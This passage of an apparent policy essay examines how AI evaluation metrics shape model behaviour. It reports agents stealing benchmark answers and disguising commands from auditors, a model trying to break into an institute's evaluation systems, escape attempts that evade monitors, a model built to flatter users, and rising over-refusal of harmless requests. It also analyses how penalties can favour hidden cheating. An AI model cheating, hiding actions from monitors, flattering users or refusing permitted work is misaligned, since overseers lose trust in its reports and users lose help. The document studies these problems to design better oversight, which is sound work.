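They concentrated on the tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. If a model can honestly solve the other 700, it scores 78%. If it also submits stolen answers to the 198, it scores 100%, and a scorer that checks only the answers can't tell the difference. An evaluator would then have reported a large gain in hacking ability on the tasks in question. (The agents had of course displayed some hacking ability, but not the kind the score was meant to count.)

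A sudden run of successes on tasks that no model has solved before is therefore a reason to check how the model solved them. Evaluators could get clearer evidence by including a few impossible tasks, since a model can't have reached a correct answer to one of those by solving it. However, when the AI Security Institute accidentally misconfigured a cyber test and made it impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but impossible tasks seem to provoke this behaviour, so they belong only in a very well isolated environment.

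The evaluator also needs records the agents can't alter. The ExploitGym agents wrongly believed that the scorer would audit their transcripts, and disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. A regulator can also check for mismatches between an agent's own record and a log kept outside its reach.

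### When a penalty favours hidden cheating

After the incident, OpenAI started expanding its graders to judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. The obvious next step is to withhold the reward whenever a grader catches an agent cheating. In November 2026, the evolutionary biologist Hochberg built a simple mathematical model of when this penalty stops cheating and when it only makes cheating harder to see.

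An agent in this model receives a reward of 1 for completing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a hidden way, or report that the task has no solution. Any cheating reduces the reward by k, and hiding it reduces the reward by a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with a lower probability d_K. Training gradually favours whichever action yields the most reward.

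Under a penalty, open cheating pays 1 − d_O − k on average, and hidden cheating pays 1 − d_K − c − k. Hidden cheating therefore pays more if

d_O − d_K > c

In words, hiding is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of getting caught by more than it costs. In Hochberg's example, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, hiding costs 0.02, and cheating costs 0.01. The difference in detection is 0.8, or 40 times the cost of hiding. Honest work costs 0.05, which gives these average payoffs:

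| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus pay for honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gives up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Hides its cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Correctly reports an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

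Without a penalty for detected cheating, open cheating earns the highest reward. With the penalty, the agent does better by working honestly on tasks that it is confident it can solve, because honest work earns 0.95 and hidden cheating only 0.87. On an unsolvable task, honest work earns nothing, so the agent does better by hiding its cheating. The penalty alone would prevent this only if the monitor caught more than 97% of hidden cheating. An agent that can't tell which tasks are solvable will also hide its cheating on any task that it thinks has more than about an 8% chance of being unsolvable.

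If 30% of tasks are unsolvable, the share of episodes that the company's monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, although the agent still cheats in 30% of episodes. Cheating can actually decline at first, because hidden cheating starts out rare and takes time to spread. An official who received only the monitor's figures would have no reason to doubt them.

Hochberg proposes treating disagreement between two monitors as a sign of hidden cheating. The company uses one monitor in training, and an independent body keeps the other, which plays no part in training or in choosing which version to release. If the second monitor catches 60% of hidden cheating, it flags 18% of episodes while the first flags 3%. An audit of about 50 episodes has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that wide. Agreement between the monitors is only weak evidence that the agent isn't cheating, however, since it may have learned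 to evade both.

### Removing the reward, or paying for honesty

Withdrawing the reward for all cheating, by contrast, works whether or not the monitor notices. A developer might do this by repairing the flaw in a test that made cheating possible, for example by stopping an agent from editing the tests that check its code. The reward for hidden cheating is then −0.03, less than the reward for giving up. But developers mostly repair flaws they know about, and they know about the ones their monitors detect, so repairs can also leave behind the kinds of cheating that monitors miss.

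Rewarding an agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible gives it a better option than cheating. The reward has to exceed what hidden cheating earns, which in the example is 0.87, nearly the full reward for solving a task. The developer also has to check some reports, or the agent will call difficult tasks impossible. If the developer checks 20% of reports and gives no reward for those it finds false, a false report on a solvable task earns 0.80, less than honest work. Checking more reports can make hidden cheating more attractive, because an agent that is unsure whether a task is solvable risks losing the reward if it reports the task as impossible. When 20% of reports are checked, the agent still prefers hidden cheating on tasks that it thinks have an 8% to 35% chance of being impossible. When 14% are checked, there is no range in which it prefers hidden cheating.

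The timing of the rewards seems to matter too. When Hochberg introduced the penalty and the reward together in simulations of a small neural network, hidden cheating still prevailed in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. OpenAI's expanded graders will also reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task.

Hochberg chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has tested whether the conditions hold in the training of real language models. The calculation also treats detection rates as fixed, while real monitors and models both change. The AI Security Institute's latest results suggest that such changes matter. 凤凰网 reports that in the institute's weakest simulated test environment, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions, compared with less than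 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes. In the technical report behind those results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Experiments on real models give the theory mixed support. In one that Hochberg reviews, developers penalised a model whenever a second model found signs of cheating in the first one's reasoning. After long training, the first model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. In another, Anthropic penalised cheating that was easy to detect, and the cheating stopped.

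Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers rewarded models for passing a visible coding test and penalised them when a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal states, found signs of deception. A model that passes the visible test much more often than the full set of tests has probably written code just to pass the visible one. The gap between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 53% of runs with the weakest penalty, 34% with a medium one and 14% with the strongest, although a careless reader of the theory might expect stronger penalties to make such gaps more common.

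The probe's scores were still an unreliable measure of which models were honest. Of the 266 runs, 119 received a low deception score, but in 75 of those, the model's scores on the visible test and the full set differed by more than ten points. A public body that buys or approves a coding model could check for the same gap by giving the model some of the tests and withholding the rest.

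## How the choice of metric changes what gets built

A metric can change a product even when nobody cheats. Developers put more work into the qualities that count towards a score, partly at the expense of other qualities.

### Effort across several tasks

The standard theory of this effect comes from the economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

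The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose the company has 50 engineers to divide between making its model refuse dangerous requests and making it answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each task yields a benefit equal to the square root of the number of engineers working on it, because the easy improvements come first. If the company cares equally about both, it assigns 25 engineers to each and the public gets 5 + 5 = 10 units of benefit.

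A regulator then starts rewarding refusals, which makes work on refusals worth seven times as much to the company as work on harmless requests. The company now does best with 49 engineers on refusals and one on harmless requests, for a total benefit of 7 + 1 = 8. The refusal score has gone up by 40%, but the total benefit has gone down by 20%. The company might also hire more engineers because of the reward, but with the same 49-to-1 split it would need about 78 in total to get back to a benefit of 10.

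Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention, and that sometimes there should be no reward. For example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If a bonus for finishing on time would make the builder take no care at all, and careless work is worthless, a fixed fee is better. This assumes that people do some good work without a bonus.

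The theory's prediction changes when work on one task makes the other easier. A model that interpreted requests more accurately could refuse more of the dangerous ones and answer more of the harmless ones, so rewarding either might improve both. A regulator therefore needs to know whether improving one quality makes the other harder to improve.

### Applying the theory to AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to a model in training. They prove that if the scoring covers only some of the qualities people care about, and the model responds to the scoring, it will put too little effort into the rest. They measure the effect with a distortion index for each quality:

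D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ)

Here w is how much the quality matters to people, r is how heavily the scoring rewards it, and λ is how much the scoring drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to goals the model has already learned. If the scoring leaves out a quality, r is zero.

Suppose user approval, accuracy and brevity matter equally (w = 1), λ is 0.6, and the scoring gives approval a weight of 1.5, accuracy 0.5 and brevity nothing. The indices are 1.3, 0.7 and 0.4. With square-root returns, as in the engineers example, the model devotes 72% of its effort to approval, 21% to accuracy and 7% to brevity, when each should get a third. Accuracy suffers even though the scoring includes it. (Wang and Huang treat an index of 1 as the line between too much effort and too little, but the line depends on the other qualities. Here it is about 0.88.)

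They expect the problem to get worse as models use more tools, because evaluators have to check each tool and how the tools work together. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools require 55 checks and 20 require 210. A developer that can run five checks per tool would complete 91% of the checks for 10 tools and 48% for 20.

The proof shows that some distortion is inevitable under its assumptions, but not that it is large. If λ were 0.1 in the example, the shares of effort would be 39%, 32% and 29%, which is close to ideal. Work on a scored quality can also improve an unscored one. The paper reports no experiments, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from real cases.

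### Refusals and over-refusal

A refusal rate is easy to measure, but a model can raise it by also refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal with 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in groups of three, each with the same kind of task but a different target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. A separate set of 15 requests had an openly harmful purpose.

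| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, high-risk target | Difference | Refused, openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 37.8 points | 10.7% |
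| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 points | 1.3% |

Kimi had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it hardly distinguished between harmless and high-risk targets. Grok distinguished between them best but ranked seventh on overall refusals. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals on harmless targets more than doubled, while refusals on high-risk targets were already at 100% and could not rise.

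The difference column counts every refusal on a high-risk target as correct. This is debatable because those requests also had a research purpose, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, and a scientist looking for an antidote would want an answer.

These results are only weak evidence that a metric caused over-refusal, because Anthropic may have tightened its safeguards out of concern about biological weapons rather than to raise a score. Nearly all refusals from its models (99.8%) fell under the same reason, "safety policy", which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a standard filter. They therefore interpret the results as describing the service customers use rather than the model alone.

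Across models, over-refusal and helping with harm seem unrelated. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) analysed 7.1 million responses from 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation across 72 models.

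A developer could still face a trade-off within each model. Comparisons between developers could hide it, because those with better methods may do well on both measures. Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained a search agent with rewards for safety and helpfulness, then trained a version without the helpfulness reward. The second version refused more than twice as often on 300 requests designed to reveal over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that an existing safety-training method called R2D made models refuse most harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too.

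### OpenAI's move to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed the reward it uses to train its models. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this fails. OpenAI's o3 gave a full answer when a user asked for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but refused when the user asked for the same details in more suspicious words.

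For GPT-5, OpenAI began scoring the answer instead. One grader rates its helpfulness and another its safety, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. In a hypothetical example, a complete but dangerous answer would get 1 × 0 = 0, a blunt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe general overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

OpenAI tested the change on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts. Answers from the version trained with the new method were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of the safe answers was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. A blunt refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so part of the gain comes from how helpfulness was defined.

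Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's safety rules, also preferred the new version. They rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the old one, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think its failures there were probably less severe. Together with *SafeSearch*, this experiment is the best evidence here that the choice of reward changes a model's behaviour, because the researchers tried to keep everything else the same.

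### User approval and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company started withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, its usual tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

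User approval therefore misled the company both in training and in the decision to release the model. A trial that measures what users like can't show that a model has become too eager to please them.

The evidence that the ratings caused the flattery is fairly good but incomplete. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and had little to gain from blaming its own choice of reward. But it changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and its account gives no results for a version without the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still finds the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good.

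### Whether legal thresholds have changed models

Legal thresholds could also affect what companies build. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, warned that a company that crossed the European or American compute threshold would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies". (The American threshold came from an executive order that is no longer in force.)

Developers can sometimes avoid a compute threshold with little sacrifice. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could get under the European threshold by cutting about a tenth of the computing. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, waiting about three weeks would make up for the lost computing. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that improve a model while saving training compute, and warns that developers could use them to avoid legal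 duties.

There is no documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model just under a legal compute threshold, though some models do fall below one. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduces, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model and that later ones would be much bigger, which doesn't suggest a plan to stay under the threshold. According to Kaplan's disclosure of December 2026, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year also took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but developers want to save computing regardless of thresholds. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that researchers have their own incentives to find cheaper training methods.

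If avoidance were common, models would cluster just below the threshold. If 15 models fell close to it and each were equally likely to land on either side, 12 or more would land below it less than 2% of the time. But outsiders can't run this test reliably, because developers rarely publish their training compute and estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A regulator could run it if developers had to report all large training runs in confidence, including those somewhat below the threshold.

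Evidence about other limits is just as scarce. For example, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss would push work towards reinforcement learning, but nobody has tried such a limit.

### Who gains from a test

A test with a fixed cost is hardest on small companies. A $500,000 evaluation costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $5 million. Some small companies would probably stop training their own models and build on a large developer's approved model. A public body can reduce this effect by paying for the first test or by requiring expensive tests only for models that fail a cheap screening test.

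The language of a test can also affect what gets built. Airavata's developers tuned it for Hindi, but it refused 40.7% of harmless requests on an English benchmark. That poor score could reflect bad safety training or simply the use of English. If a government bought models based on such scores, developers would have a reason to improve their models' English first, even for products meant for Hindi speakers.

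Testing in a local language would not automatically favour local companies, though. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) compares Korean and global models on harmful and harmless requests. One Korean model, Solar Open, rarely helped with harmful requests but refused about 19% of harmless ones, the most of any model. Three other Korean models rarely refused harmless requests but helped with harmful ones more often than the typical model.

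Testing the model alone discourages safeguards outside it. Suppose one company trains its model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests. Another company's model refuses 80%, and a separate filter blocks 95% of the rest, so its product also stops 99%. A test of the models alone scores them 99% and 80%, which gives the second company a reason to rely less on the filter and more on the model, even if the filter is cheaper and easier to update.

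CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that AI rules need a clear justification for favouring one way of dividing this work between companies. It adds that much of the risk from AI agents depends on how companies deploy them. It therefore makes sense to test a hosted service as customers receive it. If people can download the model, the regulator should also test it on its own, because a user can leave out the filter.

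### Paired metrics, minimum scores and weighted totals

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to measure it alongside refusals of dangerous requests, as China does with its two banks of questions. A regulator should keep the two rates separate and set a pass mark for each, because subtracting one from the other, as in the difference column above, can hide a failure to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.4 Mini beats Claude Opus 4.7 on that difference, by 37.8 points to 23.4, even though GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 10.7% of the openly harmful requests and Opus refused all of them.

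A weighted total can hide even more. In this invented example, capability counts for 60% and each of the two safety scores for 20%:

| Model | Capability | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted total | Minimum of 80 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 95 | 84 | Fails |
| B | 80 | 85 | 80 | 81 | Passes |
| C | 95 | 79 | 95 | 92 | Fails |

Model A helps with 60% of dangerous requests but has a higher total score than Model B, because each extra point of capability makes up for three points lost on refusals. The totals alone don't show this trade-off.

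Wang and Huang go too far when they object to any single overall score because it compresses many qualities into one number. If a total included every quality and weighted each by its value to the public, the company in the first example would go back to assigning 25 engineers to each task. But nobody can measure every quality or agree on the weights. Fixed weights also imply that enough capability can make up for any amount of danger.

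Minimum scores prevent this, but they create a sharp cut-off. Model C fails by one point, which could easily be chance in a test of 500 requests. A good model with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing them all, so each test needs a large sample or a retake with new questions. Once a company has reached every minimum, it also has no further reward for improving. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does in training, is a compromise that lowers the total sharply for a very low score without a cut-off. It would give A 36, B 54 and C 71 out of 100.

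For a public rule, minimum scores are the safest choice for serious harms, and a weighted total can then rank the models that pass. Even modest minimums can help. If the regulator in the first example also required a benefit of at least 4 from the work on harmless requests, the company would assign 16 engineers to it and 34 to refusals. The total benefit would be 9.8, almost as high as without the distorting reward.

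Some qualities can't be measured well enough to set even a minimum score. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can restrict competing activities when it can't reward the work it wants. A regulator with no good test for flattery could similarly restrict the use of approval ratings in training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A government could split its safety budget the same way, paying for jailbreak resistance by results and giving fixed grants for research whose value is harder to score.

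## Paying public money for measured results

Economists call research grants push funding because the grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. With pull funding, a government names the result it wants and pays only if somebody delivers it. It can offer a prize for passing a test or make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product at a set price before the product exists.

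### ZEW's proposal for safety prizes

Rehse and Valet (2024) propose an EU Safe Generative AI Innovation Program in *Safe AI Made in the EU* to correct what they see as a market failure. A developer keeps much of the profit from a more capable model but bears only a fraction of the harm when the model spreads disinformation, makes weapons information easier to find or gives bad advice in hospitals and courts, so it invests too little in safety. A government can respond with bans, taxes or rewards. Rehse and Valet count legal liability as a tax because it makes unsafe products more expensive to sell. In their view, the EU already had bans and taxes, but its rewards went to AI in general.

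The market failure is clearer for some harms than for others. The victims of a poisoning are usually not the developer's customers. But a lawyer who gets an invented court case from a chatbot is a customer and can switch to a competitor, so developers already have a commercial reason to improve factual correctness, the example of a safety metric that Rehse and Valet give.

Under the proposal, the EU would define a series of milestones, each requiring a level of safety and a level of general performance. Performance is included because a model that generates nothing is perfectly safe. The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a sum fixed in advance, and the others could compete for the next one. Firms, universities and other institutions could enter with any technical approach, and a board of experts would advise on the measures and the sums. The EU could also require entrants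 to be based in Europe or to release their models openly, but Rehse and Valet would add these requirements only if they leave the incentives unchanged.

Rehse and Valet chose a series of milestones because of how developers financed capability research. Investors put in billions once developers could show that larger models trained on more data improved predictably. They hope developers will find a similarly predictable way to improve safety with more investment. Nobody knows whether one exists, but if it doesn't, the EU keeps the prize money.

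For safety, they would measure results by red teaming, which they think probably can't be gamed because different testers take different approaches. For general performance, they suggest public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, which they call difficult to game. Singh and colleagues later uncovered private variants on the Arena, which undermines that judgement. If a milestone required a score within 20 points of the leader, the 22 points a company gained by luck from submitting 27 equally good variants would let it pass with a model that was really 40 points behind.

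The judgement about red teaming has held up better, since a developer can't train a model on attacks that nobody has invented yet. But if the EU paid for "no jailbreak found", either no developer would qualify or the money would go to whichever one got the least persistent testers. A milestone therefore has to specify the testing effort, for example five teams working for 40 hours each. In a race, the date matters too, because a developer tested in September may face more practised attackers than one tested in March. Testing a reference model alongside each entrant would show how much this affected the results.

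No government appears to have adopted the proposal. The EU has continued to run AI contests since then, but for larger models.

### How large the prize has to be

A prize has to be large enough to cover a developer's costs and the risk of losing. Suppose four equally good developers would each have to spend €30 million, and there is a 60% chance that one of them reaches the milestone. Each has a 15% chance of winning, so the prize would have to be €200 million (€30 million / 0.15) for a developer to break even on average.

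The figure changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Each entrant's chance | Prize needed | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four entrants, 60% chance that one succeeds | 15% | €200 million | €120 million |
| The same, but each also expects €12 million in other income from the work | 15% | €120 million | €72 million |
| As in the first row, but the prize comes three years after the spending and investors want 10% a year | 15% | €266 million | €160 million |
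| Eight entrants, 84% chance that one succeeds | 10.5% | €286 million | €240 million |

In the first row, the average payout equals the four developers' total costs, so the government saves nothing on average compared with giving each of them a €30 million grant. The government gains because the developers bear the risk of failure, and those who know their chances are poor stay out. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) quotes the European Commission's figure of €1 billion in funding calls earmarked to promote the use of AI, which is five times the size of a single €200 million prize.

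Entrants rarely have equal chances of success. If one developer has a 45% chance and three others have 5% each, a €67 million prize is enough to attract the leader, but the others would need €600 million. A €200 million prize would then attract only the leader and overpay it. The government also gets less for its money if somebody would have reached the milestone anyway. If the prize raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, an average payout of €120 million comes to €600 million per additional success.

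Developers know their costs and chances of success much better than officials do, and have an incentive to exaggerate the costs. Rehse and Valet therefore suggest a survey method called choice-matching. The responsible EU body would first announce that it intends to commit significant funding, then ask developers to register. Only registered developers could win the next reward. The body would ask a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to be first to reach the milestone, and how much they would pay for advanced AI chips. Ideally, each respondent would then have to buy the chips at the price named by another respondent with a similar minimum reward. Officials would use the range of stated minimums to choose a reward that attracts enough developers and fits the budget.

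The chip purchase is meant to make exaggeration expensive. This assumes that developers with costlier plans also value chips more highly. Suppose a developer really needs €200 million and values the chips at €2 million. If it claims to need €300 million, it is matched in the survey with a developer that does need that much and offers €3 million for the chips. The exaggerating developer then pays €3 million too, which is €1 million more than the chips are worth to it.

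That penalty is small compared with the prize. If the exaggeration raises the prize by just €10 million, a developer with a 15% chance of winning gains €1.5 million on average, more than it loses on the chips. A developer that understates its minimum gets cheap chips, so only the fear of a smaller prize discourages understatement. The assumption about chips can also fail, since a team with expensive staff and an efficient method may need a large reward but few chips. Rehse and Valet acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the mechanism or collude, and collusion would be easy with only a handful of serious developers. However, Rehse and Valet want only a rough estimate, and would rather set the reward too high than too low.

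A simpler way to set the prize is to start low and raise it every six months until somebody claims it. A developer that has reached the milestone could wait for a larger sum, but it would risk losing the prize to a rival. This works less well when one developer is far ahead.

### One milestone in full: factual correctness

Rehse and Valet give the example of how often a model's statements are correct when the user explicitly asks for facts. Plain accuracy would be a bad measure of this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can only gain by guessing if a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

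They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, the score is

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- minus t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer

A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points from answering. This is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that knows its own chances does best by following the instruction. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints a penalty of two, which does not follow from its own formula.)

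Suppose Model A answers all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Model B answers 600, gets 540 right and declines the rest. By plain accuracy, A wins by 70% to 54%. Here is how the two sets of answers score at different values of t:

| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 540 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 480 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −200 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2,000 | 0 |

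B overtakes A when t is above 0.4, so the choice of t can determine who gets the money. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but this harm differs between users and applications. They think stating the threshold in the test matters more than choosing the perfect one, because a model can then adjust to it.

The rule rewards correct answers as well as declining to answer when a model is likely to be wrong. A third model that answered every question and got 900 right would score 600 at t = 0.75, well ahead of B. A developer could therefore win the prize just by training a larger model. Testing at several thresholds makes this harder. At t = 0.95 a wrong answer loses 19 points, and the third model would score −1,000 if it still answered every question.

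Published scores for current leading models under this rule are hard to find, so a government would have to test several of them before choosing a pass mark. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models adjust their answers to a stated threshold. In May 2025, however, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to adjust to the threshold, and reports that an earlier method failed to teach them to behave differently at different thresholds. Progress on this kind of test therefore seems possible but not automatic, which makes it a suitable target for a prize.

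The contract also has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a model just below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer can take ten tests with new questions, the chance of an undeserved prize is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. A cap of two attempts reduces this to 10%. But the prize goes to the first developer to pass, and if four such developers have two attempts each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is still 34%. To keep the overall risk at 5% across all eight attempts, each test needs a false-pass rate of about 0.6%.

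Wrong answers lose so many points that scores vary more than plain accuracy does. Model B's score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 31 points, roughly twice the standard error of its number of right answers. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 14 points per 1,000. If the government wants a true score of 400 per 1,000 and a false-pass rate of 0.6%, the pass mark on the 5,000-question test has to be about 435 per 1,000.

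A complete milestone could then look like this:

- The developer submits a fixed version of its model, and the submission date decides who was first.
- Independent writers produce 5,000 new questions after the submission, and every model gets the same access to web search.
- Each question states that t is 0.75, and the model must score at least 435 points per 1,000 questions.
- On a smaller set at t = 0.95, the model must score above zero.
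- The model must do about as well as a named reference model on private tests of writing, coding and other useful work.
- Each developer gets two attempts.
- The first developer to pass receives the prize after an independent panel has settled disputes about the answers.

The dispute panel matters more than in an ordinary exam. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses four points, because it scores minus three instead of plus one. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, about 11 of Model B's right answers would be marked wrong, and it would lose about 43 points.

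### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a prize contest called AIxCC from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. The contest shows how much work a good scoring formula takes even when results are fairly easy to check. If an input makes a program crash, the flaw is real, and if a repair stops the crash and the program still works, the repair is at least plausible. The organisers also knew most of the right answers because they had planted the flaws themselves, writing new ones that AI models would not have seen in training.

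AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives two points for proving a flaw, six for repairing it and one for correctly judging whether a warning from another tool is genuine. A system could earn up to seven more for linking findings about the same flaw, but lost the same amount if the link was wrong. The value of proofs, repairs and judgements fell steadily to half by the deadline. The total for each piece of software was then multiplied by

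1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that at once proved a flaw, repaired it and linked the two would get 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, and one that did so at the last moment would get six. If the first system also submitted three useless repairs, r would fall to 50% and its score to 11.25. Three failures therefore cost less than a point, while one more successful repair could bring six, so the formula left plenty of room for guessing.

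The mild penalty for inaccurate submissions still decided second place. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the team Theori had 227 points before penalties and the company Trail of Bits had 220. Theori lost 16.3 points, mostly for bursts of inaccurate submissions on a few tasks, and finished third, which paid $1.5 million less than second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The prize can't account for all of the improvement, because AI models got better during that year and the tasks changed. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The finalists had to release their systems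 as open-source software, so the public can use them.

The average cost was about $152 per successful task. This counts only the $359,000 that the teams spent on computing and AI models in the final, according to AIxCC. DARPA also awarded $2 million to each of the seven finalists after the semifinal and $8.5 million to the top three after the final. Trail of Bits (2025) explains that finalists could use the first award to improve their systems for the final. This prize for past results therefore worked like a grant for the next year, and it allowed small teams that could not have financed the work themselves to compete.

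The final scores are a poor guide to which methods were best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to how stable their systems were. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the leading systems. The researchers conclude that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of them were on the winning team, Team Atlanta, or among the contest's organisers. The scores' dependence on stability matters less if the government wants tools that run unattended for days, since reliability is part of what it is buying, but it would be a serious defect if the government used the ranking to decide which research to fund.

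Automatic checks also accepted many bad repairs, which a government that paid on those checks alone would have paid for. Zhang and colleagues ran two general AI repair tools on the contest's flaws and had experts read every repair that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's repairs and 46% of the other's. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. For the top two teams in the contest, Zhang and colleagues put the rate at 16% to 21%.

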